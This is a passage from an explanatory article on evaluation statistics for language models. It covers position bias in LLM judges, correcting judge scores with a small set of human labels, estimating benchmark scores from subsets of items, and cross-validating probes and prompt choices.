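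Asking the judge which of two responses is better almost removes the limit. In a smaller experiment with 11 systems, one judge could reach a reliability of 0.986. Such comparisons are subject to position bias, however. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its response first, which is more than the median published improvement in win rate (7.0 points). Running every comparison in both orders cancels the average effect, but chance error remains. With 500 items and one judge, a difference in win rate must reach about 10 points to be detectable.

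### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

If the real target is human opinion, a small set of human labels can correct the judge. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adapts a method called prediction-powered inference to small evaluations. The judge scores every item, and people score a random subset. The corrected average is

human average on the subset + λ × (judge average on all items − judge average on the subset)

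If the judge is always half a point too generous, the error appears in both judge averages and cancels. If the subset happens to contain easy items, the judge's scores on the other items lower the estimate. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is close to 0 when the judge's scores are poor predictors of the human scores.

The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between judge and human scores. With N_lab human labels among N items, the estimate is about as precise as

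N_lab/(1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

human labels alone. Suppose the team has human labels for 200 outputs and judge scores for 10,000. If ρ² is 0.4, its 200 labels do the work of 329, and the standard error of an 80% score falls from 2.8 points to 2.2. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. He also advises at least 30 human labels for each condition under comparison, and his software reports nothing below 15.

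The correction is still needed when the judge agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations with 5-point ratings, tests on raw judge scores gave the most false positives when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a slight preference, such as for longer answers, can look like a precise, significant difference.

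In an example with simulated data, a new writing style improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the judge rewarded length. On 60 items, the raw judge scores changed by −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Their agreement with human scores was 0.83. After a correction based on 15 human labels per condition, the estimated gain was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

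The method works only if the labelled items are a random sample and were not used to adjust the judge's instructions. A judge tuned on those items will seem more accurate than it is.

Arawjo's simulations also cover small tests without a judge. When two models were scored right or wrong on the same set of fewer than 100 items, Bonett and Price's interval for the difference between them had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

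### Estimating a benchmark score from part of the benchmark

Benchmark compression runs a model on only some of the items to save time and money. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on it. In some earlier work on widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items gave results close to those of the full set. This is possible because models' results on different items overlap heavily, so researchers can use earlier models' results to estimate a new model's full score from its score on a few items.

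The simplest method is to average the model's scores on a random subset of the benchmark. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the score on 50 random items out of 500 has a standard error of 5.4 points around the full-benchmark score. The full-benchmark score has its own standard error of 1.8 points around the model's true performance, which no method of shrinking the benchmark can remove.

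*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways to predict a new model's benchmark score from 50 items, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. Fitting a regression to earlier models' results on a random subset of items cut the average error by 37% compared with simply averaging the new model's scores on a random subset. It beat most methods that choose their items carefully, including the previous best, which cut the error by 30%. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) also treats the task as a regression problem. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, two standard statistical techniques beat every other method tested.

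These gains depend on new models resembling old ones. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to weaker models and applied them to stronger ones, none of the earlier methods consistently beat the plain random average. A method they adapted, which uses predictions only to adjust the random average, still beat it, but modestly. This matters because people usually most want to test new models that may be better than all earlier ones.

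In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 70 benchmarks, keeping 2% to 50% of the items. The table gives the average distance from the full-benchmark score, in points.

| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal | 10 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random subset | 3.47 | 3.24 | 6.14 |
| TinyBenchmarks | 3.65 | 3.40 | 6.27 |
| ZipBench | 3.23 | 3.19 | 6.01 |
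| Anchor Points | 6.52 | 6.53 | 8.26 |
| BestRand | 2.92 | 2.87 | 5.43 |

On average, the random subset did nearly as well as the best published methods, but a few draws had much larger errors. If a subset is easy, nearly every model scores too high on it, and testing more models does not average this out. The paper's method, BestRand, draws many random subsets, runs a few models that take little compute, and keeps the subset on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool. BestRand did best, but only by about half a point, and the comparison leaves out regression on a random subset, which did well in the earlier study.

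Compressing a benchmark to fewer items is useful when the full benchmark is expensive to run, as with long agent tasks, and for quick checks during development. The survey found no fraction of items that is always safe to drop, and distinguishing two models with similar performance may take almost the whole set. Someone with only 200 labelled items should use them all.

### Where resampling applies again

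Resampling becomes useful as soon as the team fits anything to its labelled items, even if the large model never changes. The team might train a probe (a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations), fine-tune the model's last layer, choose a prompt, or set the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Each of these procedures uses training data, and the team can repeat it within every fold.

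Five-fold cross-validation of a probe would use all 200 items for testing. The result would measure how well the procedure of training a probe works on this language model, but not how a retrained language model would do. Larsen used the same design to predict which of his 876 requests would get unstable responses. His logistic regression on simple features such as word count had a cross-validated AUC of 0.73.

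Arawjo gives an example with far fewer labels. He wrote eight prompts asking a small language model to sort customer support tickets and ran them all on 120 labelled tickets. He drew 20 of those tickets at random, 5,000 times, and picked the prompt with the highest score on each draw. In 43% of draws, that prompt was not the best on all 120 tickets. With 20 tickets, a careful paired comparison ruled out even the worst prompt only 3% of the time, but with 80 tickets, it did so 97% of the time.

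Someone with only the 20 tickets could cross-validate the choice of prompt, which removes the upward bias from reporting the best of eight scores. If the prompts are fixed in advance, this takes no new queries, because the model has already answered every ticket under every prompt. The standard error would still be about 11 percentage points for a prompt that is right 60% of the time, and only more labelled tickets can reduce it substantially.
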